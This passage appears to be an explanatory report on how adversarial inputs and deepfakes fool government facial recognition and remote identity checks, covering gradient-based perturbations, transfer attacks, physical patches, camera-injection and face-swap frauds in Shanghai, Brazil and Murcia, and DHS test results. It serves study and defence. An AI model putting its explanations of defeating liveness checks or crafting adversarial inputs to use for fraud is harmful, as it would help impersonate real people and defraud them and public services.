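# How adversarial inputs and deepfakes deceive government surveillance and identification systems

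## How these systems identify people and where they can be deceived

Governments use recognition software to check who is applying for a service, match travellers to their passports, search crowds for wanted people, read licence plates and find vehicles in aerial pictures. Most of it runs on neural networks, models that learn from many examples how to turn a picture or recording into an answer. These models make mistakes, some of which people cause on purpose. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong, often with a change that people ignore or barely notice. A *deepfake* is a face, voice or video that AI has generated or altered to pass as a real person's. Both exploit the steps the software uses to recognise an honest person, so this section describes those steps first.

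### From a face to a decision

Suppose a woman, Ana, walks through a railway station where the police are running live facial recognition. The software compares faces in a video feed with a *watchlist*, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for. It finds the faces in each frame that includes Ana (detection), crops hers, then rotates and scales the crop until her eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions (alignment). *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) groups alignment with noise removal as a pre-processing stage between the camera and the recognition model.

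The model turns the prepared face into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, typically a few hundred of them. Its developers have trained it so that two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of two people give dissimilar ones. No single number has to correspond to anything a person could name, such as the width of a nose. Comparing faces now means comparing lists, and a common measure is cosine similarity:

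$$s(a,b)=\frac{f(a)\cdot f(b)}{\|f(a)\|\,\|f(b)\|}$$

Here $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ are the embeddings of two pictures. The score is 1 when the embeddings point in exactly the same direction, and it is usually near 0 when the pictures show different people. The operator sets a *threshold*, and the system declares a match when the score is above it.

What happens after a match depends on where the system is used. The British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) covers a pilot at stations. The software compares a face with the watchlist only if the image is good enough. A possible match raises an alert, and a trained operator or officer then compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. The force does not allow action on an alert alone. An automatic passport gate, by contrast, can open without an officer having looked at that traveller.

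Human review of this kind can correct false alerts but not missed matches. If Ana is on the watchlist but her score stays below the threshold, the software raises no alert and gives officers no reason to look at her.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

The passport gate performs *verification* (1:1), checking whether a traveller is the person named in the passport. The station camera performs *identification* (1:N), searching for a person among many enrolled people. Both can make two kinds of error. The *false match rate* is how often the software treats two different people as the same person, and the *false non-match rate* is how often it treats pictures of the same person as different people. Raising the threshold, the similarity score required for a match, lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. No threshold eliminates both errors, because some pictures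 of the same person score lower than some pictures of different people.

A false match rate that is negligible at a gate can be a nuisance in a crowd. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a note from the US standards institute that tests face recognition software, gives the usual model. If a search consists of $N$ separate comparisons, it produces a false alert unless every one of them stays below the threshold:

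$$\text{false alert rate}=1-(1-\text{FMR})^N\approx N\times\text{FMR}$$

With a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, a gate that compares each person with one identity lets through about one impostor in a million by chance. When the software searches a watchlist, the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off an alert is approximately the FMR multiplied by the number of people on the list, as long as the result is small. For a watchlist of 10,000, that chance is about 1%, so 10,000 innocent passers-by produce about 100 false alerts. If ten people on the list also walk past and the software finds nine of them, officers receive about 109 alerts, of which nine are correct.

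Real systems do better than this invented one, but with a trade-off. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of about 4,000 walks by 401 volunteers whom the police had sent through live deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. The laboratory compared the video with roughly 180,000 custody photographs, then scaled down the number of false alerts to match the smaller watchlists that police use.

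| Threshold | Walks by listed people that the software recognised | Expected false alerts, watchlist of 18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | fewer than 1 in 20,000 |

Some police deployments have used the setting of 55, which by the formula above corresponds to roughly one false match in a hundred million comparisons. The figure of 1 in 5,700 is less reliable than it looks, since it rests on seven false alerts that three volunteers set off. The 89.3% figure has a limitation that matters more for deception. The organisers asked the volunteers to walk normally and not to look down at their phones, so the figure applies to people who are not trying to hide.

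The College of Policing, in *Key performance metrics*, warns forces against simply choosing the setting that finds the most people, because false alerts can grow beyond what officers can handle. False alert rates also vary widely between demographic groups. At threshold 50, against the full 180,000 photographs, the National Physical Laboratory measured false alerts on 0.52% of walks overall, on 2.67% of walks by Black women and on none by white volunteers. According to NIST, a group's rate depends on how many similar people are on the watchlist and how readily the software confuses them. NIST adds that a significant minority of search algorithms do not work as $N$ separate comparisons, so the simple formula fails for them.

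The trade-off between false matches and missed matches is worse at national scale. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, searched police photographs against a gallery of 12 million people. When a human reviewer could look through the candidates and no threshold applied, the best algorithms missed close to 0.1% of the people who were in the gallery. When the threshold allowed a false positive in only one search in a thousand, the two best missed between 3% and 5%. Ageing and poor images lower the scores of true matches, while twins and lookalikes raise the scores of false ones. Those algorithms are more than five years old, but attackers exploit the overlap between true and false match scores whatever the software.

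### Why small changes can fool a model

Training adjusts a model's internal weights to reduce its *loss*, a number that is large when the model's answer is wrong. An attacker can run this backwards. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker adjusts the input to raise the loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $y$ the right answer, $\delta$ the change to the picture and $\varepsilon$ the limit on the size of that change. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the altered picture can look identical to the original, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes in defining the problem.

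A toy model shows how such a small change can deceive a system. The model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, which run from 0 for black to 1 for white, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, then adds up the products to get a score. Suppose someone brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount, which is two or three levels on an ordinary 255-level brightness scale. Each pixel adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so all 10,000 together raise it by 1. If the changes were random in direction, most would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.01. A system can therefore tolerate a good deal of camera noise but still misread a picture when someone deliberately chooses an equally faint change.

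The toy model follows the argument of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With a change of size $\varepsilon$ in each of $n$ pixels and weights of average size $m$, the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$. It grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes more than before. For a neural network, which is not a simple sum, they computed the slope of the loss at each pixel and moved every pixel one equal step uphill:

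$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big)$$

In one test, a network misread 89.4% of images of handwritten digits that had been altered to deceive it, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits easily. Training a similar network on both altered and clean images cut the error rate on altered images to 17.9%, which is still far from safe.

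Researchers dispute whether deep networks fail *because* they behave like sums. If they did, a picture and its altered copy should lie in one region where the network acts as a single linear formula. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found them in different regions, with more bending along the attacker's direction than along a random one. Other theories attribute the failures to the geometry of spaces with very many dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, trained 192 networks on the same pictures at four sizes and found that smaller changes were enough to fool the networks when the pictures were larger. For one type of model, sorting photographs of vegetable seeds, the necessary distortion fell about tenfold between pictures 64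 pixels wide and pictures 400 pixels wide. They also found that real classes of images occupy far smaller regions than the geometric theories assume, and they leave the cause open. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) suggests another possible cause, the high dimensionality of the sets of inputs that a network treats as alike. The effect itself is not in doubt, but a general fix is hard to promise without an agreed cause.

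### Evasion and impersonation

An attacker attempting *evasion* wants to go undetected or unrecognised, so they try to lower the similarity score between their face today and their own stored photograph. An attacker attempting *impersonation* wants the system to accept them as a particular other person, so they try to raise the score against that person's stored photograph.

Evasion is usually easier than impersonation, as some invented scores show. Suppose the threshold for a match is 0.60, and Ana's face today scores 0.80 against her own photograph and 0.10 against that of Marta, a stranger. To evade a watchlist, Ana has to lower her score by a little over 0.20, and her embedding can end up anywhere that isn't close to someone on the list. To pass as Marta at a passport gate, she has to raise her score by more than 0.50, and her embedding has to end up close to Marta's. If the threshold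 is raised to 0.75, evasion takes a loss of just over 0.05 and impersonation a gain of over 0.65. A stricter threshold therefore makes a passport gate harder for impostors to pass but a watchlist camera easier to evade.

The gap in difficulty between impersonation and evasion can narrow. A lookalike starts much closer to the target than a stranger does, and an attacker willing to match anyone in a large database can pick the closest of thousands of faces. When the attacker controls every pixel, targeting a particular identity may add little difficulty. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that forcing a network to give one chosen wrong answer took only modestly more distortion than forcing any wrong answer, and that the difference shrank as image size increased. Their networks sorted images of seeds and food and AI-generated images, so the result may not fully apply to faces. Still, Wang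 and colleagues class about thirty of the forty physical attacks in their survey as impersonation methods, and note that such methods can generally produce evasion as well.

Video makes evasion harder. The software in the National Physical Laboratory's test recorded the highest score from each person's appearance on camera, so someone trying to avoid a match has to keep their score down for the whole walk, because one clear frame is enough to identify them. The same scoring method helps someone trying to set off a match, who needs only one good frame.

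### Four places to attack

An attacker can alter the picture in four places: the scene in front of the sensor, the channel that carries the sensor's data, the photograph a person enrols with, and the database that holds the references.

In an attack in the scene, the attacker presents something false to a real camera or microphone. Using a mask, a printed photograph, a screen or a recording played through a loudspeaker to deceive a biometric check is called a *presentation attack*. Printed patches that stop software from detecting a person at all are also used in the scene. The usual defence for identity checks is a *liveness check*, which tests whether a live person is in front of the sensor. It may check for the flatness of paper, the glare of a screen or a natural response to a prompt.

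An *injection attack* bypasses the sensor by feeding false data into the system behind the camera or microphone, as fraudsters in Shanghai did to get animated faces past a government tax service. Nothing is held up to a lens, so there is no paper edge or glare to detect. The defender has to establish that the data came from a real camera, which is difficult when the camera is in a phone that the attacker owns. A deepfake can be used in a presentation attack, by playing it on a screen in front of a phone, or in an injection attack, by feeding it in as a video stream behind the camera. The same deepfake may fail with one method and succeed with the other.

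Deception can also begin at enrollment, when someone submits a tampered photograph. A *morph*, one photograph blended from two people's faces so that both can match it, may enter a passport at the application stage. When either person uses that passport at a gate years later, even a perfect liveness check finds nothing wrong, because the face at the camera is live. The US General Services Administration's *Identity Fraud Detection Playbook* (2025), a guide for federal agencies, includes a scenario in which an identity photograph arrives electronically and may be morphed, generated or modified.

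The remaining target is the reference database. Someone with access could add, swap or delete records, and an outsider could alter pictures that a face-search company later collects from the web. Similar errors also occur without an attacker. Grother and colleagues trace some of the highest false match scores in their tests to people who were in the files under more than one identity.

### What the attacker knows

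The formula for raising the loss requires the slope at every pixel, which an attacker can compute directly only in the *white-box* case, with full access to the model's structure and weights. In the *black-box* case, the attacker can only submit inputs and may not be able to see the outputs. An applicant using an online identity check learns whether they were accepted, but a person passing a watchlist camera in a station doesn't learn the result unless an officer approaches them.

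Attackers get round this by *transfer*. They build the adversarial example on a model they have and hope it also works on the target. It often does, at least partly, because models trained for similar tasks tend to share weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues measured this between their two digit-reading networks. Examples built on the ordinary network fooled it 89.4% of the time and fooled the hardened network 19.6% of the time. Examples built on the hardened network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. Building an example against several models at once can make transfer more likely, and many of the face attacks surveyed by Wang and colleagues do this.

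Sixteen of the forty methods in that survey assume white-box access, which the survey describes as often impractical in the real world. It also notes that the attacks mostly target classic models because security research lags behind development. One early design for adversarial spectacles didn't work against later face models. A high success rate on a well-known research model is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on a commercial system a government bought last year. However, keeping a commercial model secret doesn't guarantee that it is safe. Attackers can't compute the exact gradient of a secret model, but they can use attacks developed on another model as a workable approximation.

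### From a digital file to the street

In a digital attack, the altered pixels reach the model exactly as the attacker computed them. In a physical attack, the attacker has to turn the design into an object or a pattern of light, which somebody else's camera then captures. Each stage loses information. A printer cannot reproduce every colour, and paper and cloth take ink differently. Distance shrinks a pattern to a few pixels, a turn of the head distorts it, and sunlight or a street lamp changes its colours.

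An attacker in front of a camera can't alter the wall behind them or every pixel of their own face, so physical attacks concentrate a stronger change in a small area, such as a hat, a sticker, a pair of glasses or make-up. The change can be visible as long as it doesn't attract attention. To make it work in varied conditions, researchers optimise its average effect over many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions instead of its effect on one picture. A pattern that works fairly well across all of these is rarely the strongest one for any single view.

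Compression, which discards fine detail to save space, offers only limited protection against adversarial inputs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues applied JPEG compression to pictures before passing them to networks they had trained on compressed pictures. For the seed-sorting model mentioned earlier, the distortion an attacker needed rose by about a fifth at the smallest picture size and less than doubled at the largest.

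In their survey of physical attacks on face recognition, Wang and colleagues rate the robustness of stickers to changing conditions as high and that of accessories as medium to high. They rate make-up, infrared and altered lighting as low to medium. Many cameras now filter out infrared. Nearly all the studies took place in laboratories, where the researchers chose the camera, distance and lighting. The survey cites only four that tested complete working systems in uncontrolled conditions, including phone unlocking and payment apps.

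A surveillance network is harder to deceive than a phone. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that hiding from a detector in one frame may achieve little if the system follows people over time and recovers their identity later. If an attack works in 90% of frames and each frame is an independent trial, the chance of escaping detection for 30 frames, about a second of ordinary video, is about 4%. Real frames are not independent because neighbouring ones look alike, so the true figure would be higher, but an attack tested frame by frame can still look much stronger than it would be in a station. Some networks also pair ordinary cameras with thermal ones, and a printed pattern that confuses the ordinary camera may not affect the wearer's thermal image.

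## Deepfaked faces accepted by government online services

An impostor who applies for a government service from home avoids most of the difficulties of fooling a camera in the street, because they can choose the phone, the lighting and the moment, and can often try again after a rejection. A group of fraudsters in Shanghai used this control to bypass the phone's camera during the face check.

### The Shanghai invoices

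In January 2021, prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district announced charges against two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, over a trade in false tax invoices that had run since 2018. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that the scheme deceived the identity check of the State Taxation Administration, China's national tax authority.

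Most of what is known about the method comes from *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏* (Lan, 2021), a report for the state-run *Xinhua Daily Telegraph* that quotes one of the suspects. The group used a government platform to register shell companies through which false invoices could be issued. The platform checked the face of the person registering. A member who specialised in beating face checks bought strangers' portrait photographs and matching identity-card details for 30 yuan (about US$4.60) a person. Software then animated each portrait so that the face nodded, shook its head, blinked and opened its mouth. The group carried out an injection attack by running the check on a modified phone whose camera never started, so the platform received the prepared video instead of a live picture.

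The group also got past the face check in a widely used app that manages companies' electronic business licences. They downloaded a licence and added a clerk to it, so passing the check once let the invoice sellers keep using the licence in that clerk's name.

The two accounts differ on whose face check failed. Lan writes only that the group registered companies on a "government platform", so the check may have belonged to an office other than the tax authority, which would then have relied on registrations that looked valid.

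The face matching probably worked as intended. The group made each video from the victim's own photograph, so the embedding of the face in the video would have been close to the one on file. A stricter threshold would therefore have done little to stop them. The platform failed to verify that the person shown was actually in front of the camera.

The case is therefore a poor fit for the term "adversarial example", although AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, classifies it as one. None of the accounts mentions anyone calculating a change to the picture to exploit a weakness in the recognition model. AVID's entry draws on a case study in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. A copy of that case study, Prompt Risk DB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition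 System*, describes the attackers as evading the face recognition system. In the stricter sense they did the opposite, since they needed the software to recognise someone.

AVID also repeats a common error about the money, stating that the pair "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million". The figure comes from the 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million at the time) that Lan gives as the total of price and tax written on the false invoices. This is the invoices' face value, not the amount the pair collected. If a company books a false invoice with a face value of 1 million yuan as a cost, its taxable profit falls by that amount. At China's standard company tax rate of 25%, the company saves 250,000 yuan, which the state loses. The seller collects a fee, which has to be smaller than the saving for the purchase to make sense. On those assumptions, 500 million yuan of invoices would cost the state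 at most about 125 million yuan. The true loss depends on who bought the invoices and how they used them.

By October 2021, the people who had beaten the face checks had been held criminally liable for infringing citizens' personal information, according to Yuan's (2021) report on a press conference by the Hongkou prosecutors, *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*. From that report, they appear to have been contractors who helped the invoice sellers and used the same technique for other customers, on apps for government services, security, payments and shopping. Lan puts their price at 25 to 300 yuan per job, and also found online groups of up to 300 members trading such advice and services. One seller offered a phone already modified to skip face checks for 1,650 yuan. The trade extended beyond Shanghai. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* reports that people in Guangzhou received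 prison sentences and fines for selling personal information with AI that let buyers make fake face-recognition videos.

### Why asking for a movement is not enough

A liveness check examines only pixels, on the assumption that a camera has just recorded them. If someone holds a photograph or a screen in front of a real camera, the recording may show the edge of the paper, a reflection or the fine grid of the display. A video injected in place of the camera feed need not show any of these, because nobody held a photograph or screen up to a camera.

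Prompts such as "blink" or "turn your head" test whether the face on camera makes the right movement at the right moment. A printed photograph can't do this, and an ordinary stolen video of the victim is unlikely to show the right movement on cue. The test relies on that movement being hard to produce, and software that can animate a single portrait removes most of the difficulty.

Asking for several movements in a random order helps less than it seems to. If a service chooses three prompts from a list of four movements, allowing repeats, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sequences, but a fraudster can assemble any of them from four video clips, one for each movement. With live face swapping, which puts another person's face over the fraudster's own as they move, the fraudster can follow the instructions without preparing any clips.

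This problem is hard to fix because the phone and the server handle different parts of the check. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular design in which the phone takes the pictures and a trusted server verifies them. The government or its supplier can secure only the server. If the applicant has tampered with the phone, even a server that works perfectly may be checking a fake video.

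Experts Lan interviewed therefore wanted changes to the phones. Cao Liang, of the network equipment company H3C, proposed a security module inside the phone to stop software from bypassing the camera. Zhang Xudong, of the AI security company RealAI, wanted services to refuse phone emulators, programs that imitate a phone on a computer, and more phones to support three-dimensional face recognition. Both proposals would be harder for a public service to adopt than for a bank, because a pension office can't turn away people whose phones are too old. It has to offer them another way to apply, which fraudsters can also use.

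The weakness remained after the Shanghai case. Mitchell (2025) reports in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* that in December 2025 MITRE ATLAS published a scenario in which an internal team at the biometrics company iProov injected face-swapped video into mobile identity checks. The team passed the liveness checks in a test environment and completed verification under a false identity. SecurityBrief US, carrying the same story, adds that replacing the camera's feed also removes some protections that depend on trusting the phone's hardware. iProov has an interest in publicising attacks on identity checks because it sells them, but its scenario matches what the Shanghai suspect described. Developers have responded with software that looks for signs of a substitute camera, as described in *Virtual camera detection*.

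### Brazil's "Face Off"

Brazilians use the gov.br login for federal services, so someone who controls one account can get into several services. On 13 May 2025 the Federal Police launched Operation "Face Off" against a group that had broken into gov.br accounts. According to Brownpipe's summary of the police announcement, the federal court in Brasília issued five temporary arrest warrants and 16 search and seizure warrants, which officers carried out in nine states. The suspects could face charges of aggravated unauthorised access to computer devices and criminal association.

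That summary describes the technique only briefly. The suspects "simulated the facial features of third parties" to get past the biometric check and gained full control of the victims' profiles.

The more specific claims come from commentators. In an opinion article in the newspaper *Correio Braziliense*, the cybersecurity consultant Souza Júnior (2025) puts the number of accounts at about 3,000 and lists deepfakes, simulated videos and hyper-realistic masks as methods. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2025) describes artificial blinking, smiling and head-turning, synchronised well enough to defeat the liveness check. Wearing a mask in front of a phone is a presentation attack, which better detection of skin and depth might stop. A generated video could have been used in either a presentation attack or an injection attack. The group may also have used several methods on different accounts.

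The police account supports the claim that the group impersonated account holders by simulating their faces. It doesn't establish that they used deepfakes, though the commentators' descriptions make this plausible. It also doesn't establish whether the cameras were running, which matters more for fixing the system than whether the method is called a deepfake.

According to Souza Júnior, the group got its money by claiming leftover funds held at the central bank in the names of dead people and by taking out loans in the names of living people through Meu INSS, the social security institute's app. Jornal Empresas & Negócios identifies these as *consignado* loans, whose repayments are deducted directly from the borrower's income. A pensioner might learn of such a loan only when the next pension payment was smaller than usual.

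The claims for dead people show that a face can pass a liveness check even when the account holder could not have been in front of the camera. A reliable comparison with death records would have blocked those claims without anyone having to judge a video. Fraudulent loans in the names of living pensioners are harder to stop by checking records, because the pensioner qualifies and might really want the money.

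The harm also differed from that in Shanghai, where fraudsters used strangers' faces mainly to create new companies. In Brazil, fraudsters entered existing accounts that held money or gave access to credit, so the account owners themselves could lose money.

### The second in Murcia when the face swap failed

Software decided whether to accept the face in Shanghai, but a man in Murcia, Spain, allegedly tried to deceive a person. Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* (2026) reported his arrest on 11 August 2026. The police suspect him of making 38 attempts to obtain electronic certificates under more than 30 other people's identities.

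*Дипфейк дал сбой на секунду — и раскрыл мошенника, укравшего 30 личностей* (Antipov, 2026), a report that draws on the Spanish interior ministry's announcement, describes how the suspect applied to a company authorised to issue the certificates. During a video call, one of its employees compared the suspect's face with the photograph on an identity card. The suspect held up a forged card with an altered photograph while software changed his face on screen to match it, and he used coloured lamps to imitate the card's security features.

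He therefore combined a presentation attack, in which he showed the card to a working camera, with what was in effect an injection attack, in which software altered the face after the camera recorded the video and before the company received it.

The suspect also controlled both the face and the card being compared. Checking one against the other is useful only if at least one is genuine. Here both were forgeries made to agree, so even a careful employee could have found an excellent match. A comparison with the photograph in the state's own records would be much harder to rig, although a good enough face swap of the real card holder would match that photograph too.

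During one call the software lagged and the false face disappeared for about a second. Staff saw the man's own face and told investigators. Police searched his property and seized an encrypted laptop, phones, storage devices and documents. They also traced more than 320 phone lines linked to 24 devices, most of them registered to stolen identities. Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, states in its incident entry *Reported deepfake video glitch leads to arrest of digital certificate fraudster* that he faces charges of falsifying official documents.

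The police did not say how many of the 38 applications produced a certificate, as Antipov notes. If the call with the glitch failed, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 37. The number of identities doesn't narrow that range much. He used at least 31 identities in 38 attempts, so he must have used most of them only once, but he might have dropped a name as readily after a refusal as after a success. OECD's *AI Deepfake Used for Identity Fraud Uncovered After System Malfunction in Murcia*, a machine-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, classifies the case as realised harm. The attempts and the misuse of people's identities may justify that classification, but the entry is not evidence that he obtained a certificate.

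A certificate of this kind replaces later identity checks by tying a cryptographic key to a person's confirmed identity. The holder signs a document with a secret key, and the recipient uses the matching public key to confirm that the signature is valid and the document unchanged. In Spain and elsewhere in the European Union, Antipov writes, people use certificates to sign contracts, confirm transactions and deal with government bodies online. If a certificate was issued to an impostor, his signatures pass the same check, so an office that receives his application has no technical reason to doubt it. Investigators believe that the man planned to use the certificates for financial fraud, but until someone revoked them, he could also have used them to deal with public bodies in his victims' names.

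### Paper masks and borrowed faces

Other recent frauds against government biometrics needed no AI. In December 2025, reports emerged that local government staff in Wenzhou, in eastern China, had worn printed masks of their colleagues' faces to clock in for them. According to OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks*, the attendance software accepted the masks, and surveillance cameras recorded the staff wearing them. The OECD page is a machine-written summary, so its details deserve some caution.

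This is one of the oldest kinds of presentation attack, and it suggests that the attendance system had either no liveness check or a very weak one. Unlike the victims of remote fraud, the people whose faces were on the masks were presumably happy to be impersonated. The Wenzhou attack needed only a printer, but a market for a high-tech version had existed for years. A security company manager told Lan in 2021 that some employees paid hackers 30 yuan a month to fake their face-recognition clock-ins.

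Jornal de Brasília's *Fraude no INSS usa idosos como dublês de biometria* (2026) reported in October that investigators had uncovered a more expensive fraud, of R$86 million, against Brazil's social security institute, the INSS. The fraud used the faces and fingerprints of elderly people to create "biometric doubles". The Portuguese word *dublê* means a stand-in, such as a film stunt double. If the term is accurate, a real elderly person supplied the biometrics for an identity that was not theirs.

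As with a morphed passport photograph, a liveness check cannot detect a double, because the person is alive and the fingerprints are real. Once the false identity is on file, the face also matches its reference photograph. The link between the person and the name is false, and it dates from enrolment. A search of the whole database might catch a double who appears under several names, much as US government testers found people in police files under more than one identity, but it would not catch doubles who each had only one record.

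| Case | What the checker received | Who or what checked it | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, from 2018 | Animated photographs, injected behind the camera | Software | False invoices with a face value of more than 500 million yuan |
| Gov.br, 2025 | Simulated faces, exact method not established | Software | About 3,000 accounts |
| Murcia, 2026 | A live face swap and a forged card | An employee on a video call | 38 attempts, number of certificates unknown |
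| Wenzhou, 2025 | Printed masks | Attendance software | Absent staff clocked in |
| INSS, 2026 | Real faces and fingerprints of stand-ins | Biometric checks | R$86 million |

### What the deepfake added

The cases without AI show that deepfakes changed little for some targets. A fraudster has no reason to generate a video for a machine that accepts paper. The largest sum in Brazil, R$86 million, also comes from the fraud with real faces, although it can't be compared directly with a count of 3,000 accounts.

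Deepfakes avoid some limits of paper masks and human stand-ins. A flat mask can't blink on request. A stand-in has to be found, persuaded and usually paid, and can later talk to the police. With face-swapping software, one person can appear as dozens of others without meeting any of them. The suspect in Murcia allegedly took on more than 30 identities, including the faces on their forged cards, and the published accounts mention no accomplice.

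AI played a smaller role in the Shanghai case, where the group used it to animate a stranger's photograph into footage of the required movements. A genuine recording of the victim nodding and blinking could have worked just as well. The modified phone mattered more, because it delivered the video without the telltale signs of a screen held in front of a camera. ID Tech's term for the images, "synthetic identities", overstates what the software did, since the names and faces belonged to real people and only the movements were artificial.

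Live face swapping is more useful to a fraudster than animation because it lets them respond if an employee on a video call asks an unexpected question or wants to see the card from another angle. A prepared clip would fail there. The software has to keep up with the fraudster's responses, however, and in Murcia it failed to do so for about a second.

A deepfake is only one part of a fraud. The Shanghai group also needed identity data, shell companies and customers for its invoices, and the Murcia suspect needed forged cards. Souza Júnior describes a similar division of labour in Brazil between people who tricked victims, specialists in digital manipulation and others who handled logistics. Because the fake face is cheap, the rest of the operation is easier to repeat. At the prices in Lan's report, a photograph with identity details and a face-check job together cost between 55 and 330 yuan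 (roughly US$8 to US$50), which makes the check weak protection for a loan or for a company that can issue invoices.

### The frauds nobody noticed

All three cases became public because something went wrong for the fraudsters. An investigation into invoices uncovered the faked face checks in Shanghai. In Murcia the software stalled in front of an employee, and in Wenzhou other cameras recorded the masks. Automatic face checks did not detect the fraud in any of these cases. A fraudster who passed the check, took a modest sum and stopped might leave only a victim's complaint about identity theft, with no sign that anyone had faked a face.

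Fraudsters who get caught are likely to be the ones who try most often. Suppose that a face swap visibly fails in 3% of calls (an invented figure) and that each call is independent. Someone who makes one call has a 3% chance of exposure, while someone who makes 38 has a $1-0.97^{38}$, or about 69%, chance of at least one failure. The known cases would therefore include many persistent fraudsters and few occasional ones, even if occasional fraudsters were far more common. Better face-swapping software would make this bias worse, because the most convincing fakes would be the least likely to appear in police announcements.

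Failed attacks are missing as well. A service that rejects a crude deepfake may log it as a bad picture and not report it, and a company that spots a fraud may prefer not to publicize it. Prosecutors' statistics don't provide a full count either. According to Yuan, the Hongkou office received 50 cases of infringing personal information, involving 104 people, between 2019 and October 2021, but that total includes ordinary data sales as well as face-check fraud.

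The deepfake label can also mislead in the other direction, because later accounts of a case may omit that the criminals used a mask or a stolen password. Companies that sell detection tools have little reason to correct the omission. Jornal Empresas & Negócios discusses the gov.br case alongside "DeGenerative AI", an October 2024 police operation in Brazil's Federal District against a gang that broke into bank accounts. Such cases show that criminals defeat face checks in both public and private services, but not what share of attempts succeed. The check failed most of the time if the 3,000 gov.br accounts came from 4,000 attempts, but it stopped nearly all of them if there were 4 million.

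## What United States government tests of remote identity checks found

Laboratory testers know how many attacks they made, which criminal cases don't show. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched the Remote Identity Validation Rally, or RIVR, to test software that checks the identity of people who apply for services from home. According to Biometric Update's *DHS S&T announces new remote biometric identity validation rally*, companies submitted products and researchers tested them at the Maryland Test Facility, a laboratory that can imitate real conditions of use.

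A remote identity check usually has three stages. The applicant photographs an identity document, and software judges whether the document is genuine. The applicant then takes a selfie, which must pass a liveness check and match the photograph on the document. RIVR tested each stage separately. DHS set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each measure. It calls the minimum a "threshold", although it isn't a similarity score.

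DHS published the results under code names and let companies identify themselves if they wished. Companies with good results were more eager to be named, so most of the exact figures below are for the better products.

### Matching a selfie to a licence

Part one tested 16 products with 1,632 volunteers and consumer smartphones, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten products met all the minimum standards and five met the stricter goals.

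Some products failed before comparing any faces. Several struggled to find the small printed photograph on the card and crop it correctly, but taking the selfie caused no difficulty. Three products had false non-match rates above 50%, meaning they rejected most of the genuine pairs. Yevgeniy Sirotin, a researcher at the facility, suggested that poor configuration or trouble processing the images might be the cause. DHS had seen similar trouble in an earlier programme, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*.

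Testers can measure false matches without anyone posing as an impostor by comparing each volunteer's selfie with other volunteers' documents. With 1,632 people and three phones, that gives nearly 8 million mismatched pairs. *Shufti Recognised As A Top Performer in DHS RIVR 2025* (Fayyaz, 2026) reports a similar total for the vendor Shufti's product, which made 146 false matches in 7.9 million comparisons, or about 0.002%.

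When both people in a pair came from similar demographic groups, Shufti's product made 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons, or 0.02%. That is about 11 times its rate for random pairs, and the median product's rate also rose about 11-fold. RIVTD had found a roughly tenfold rise. The higher rate is more realistic for fraud, because a thief who can choose among stolen licences is unlikely to pick one from somebody of another sex or twice their age. Only seven of the 16 products kept false matches between similar people to an acceptable level.

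The count of five products that met the goals leaves out this harder comparison. Shufti was one of the five, yet its 0.02% is twice DHS's goal of 0.01% for similar people. The vendor Paravision reports in *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* that three of the 16 products met that goal, and that only its own also met all the others. Even this test may overstate how well the software works, because the testers paired people by demographic group, whereas a criminal with hundreds of stolen licences could look for the closest face.

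### Telling real licences from forged ones

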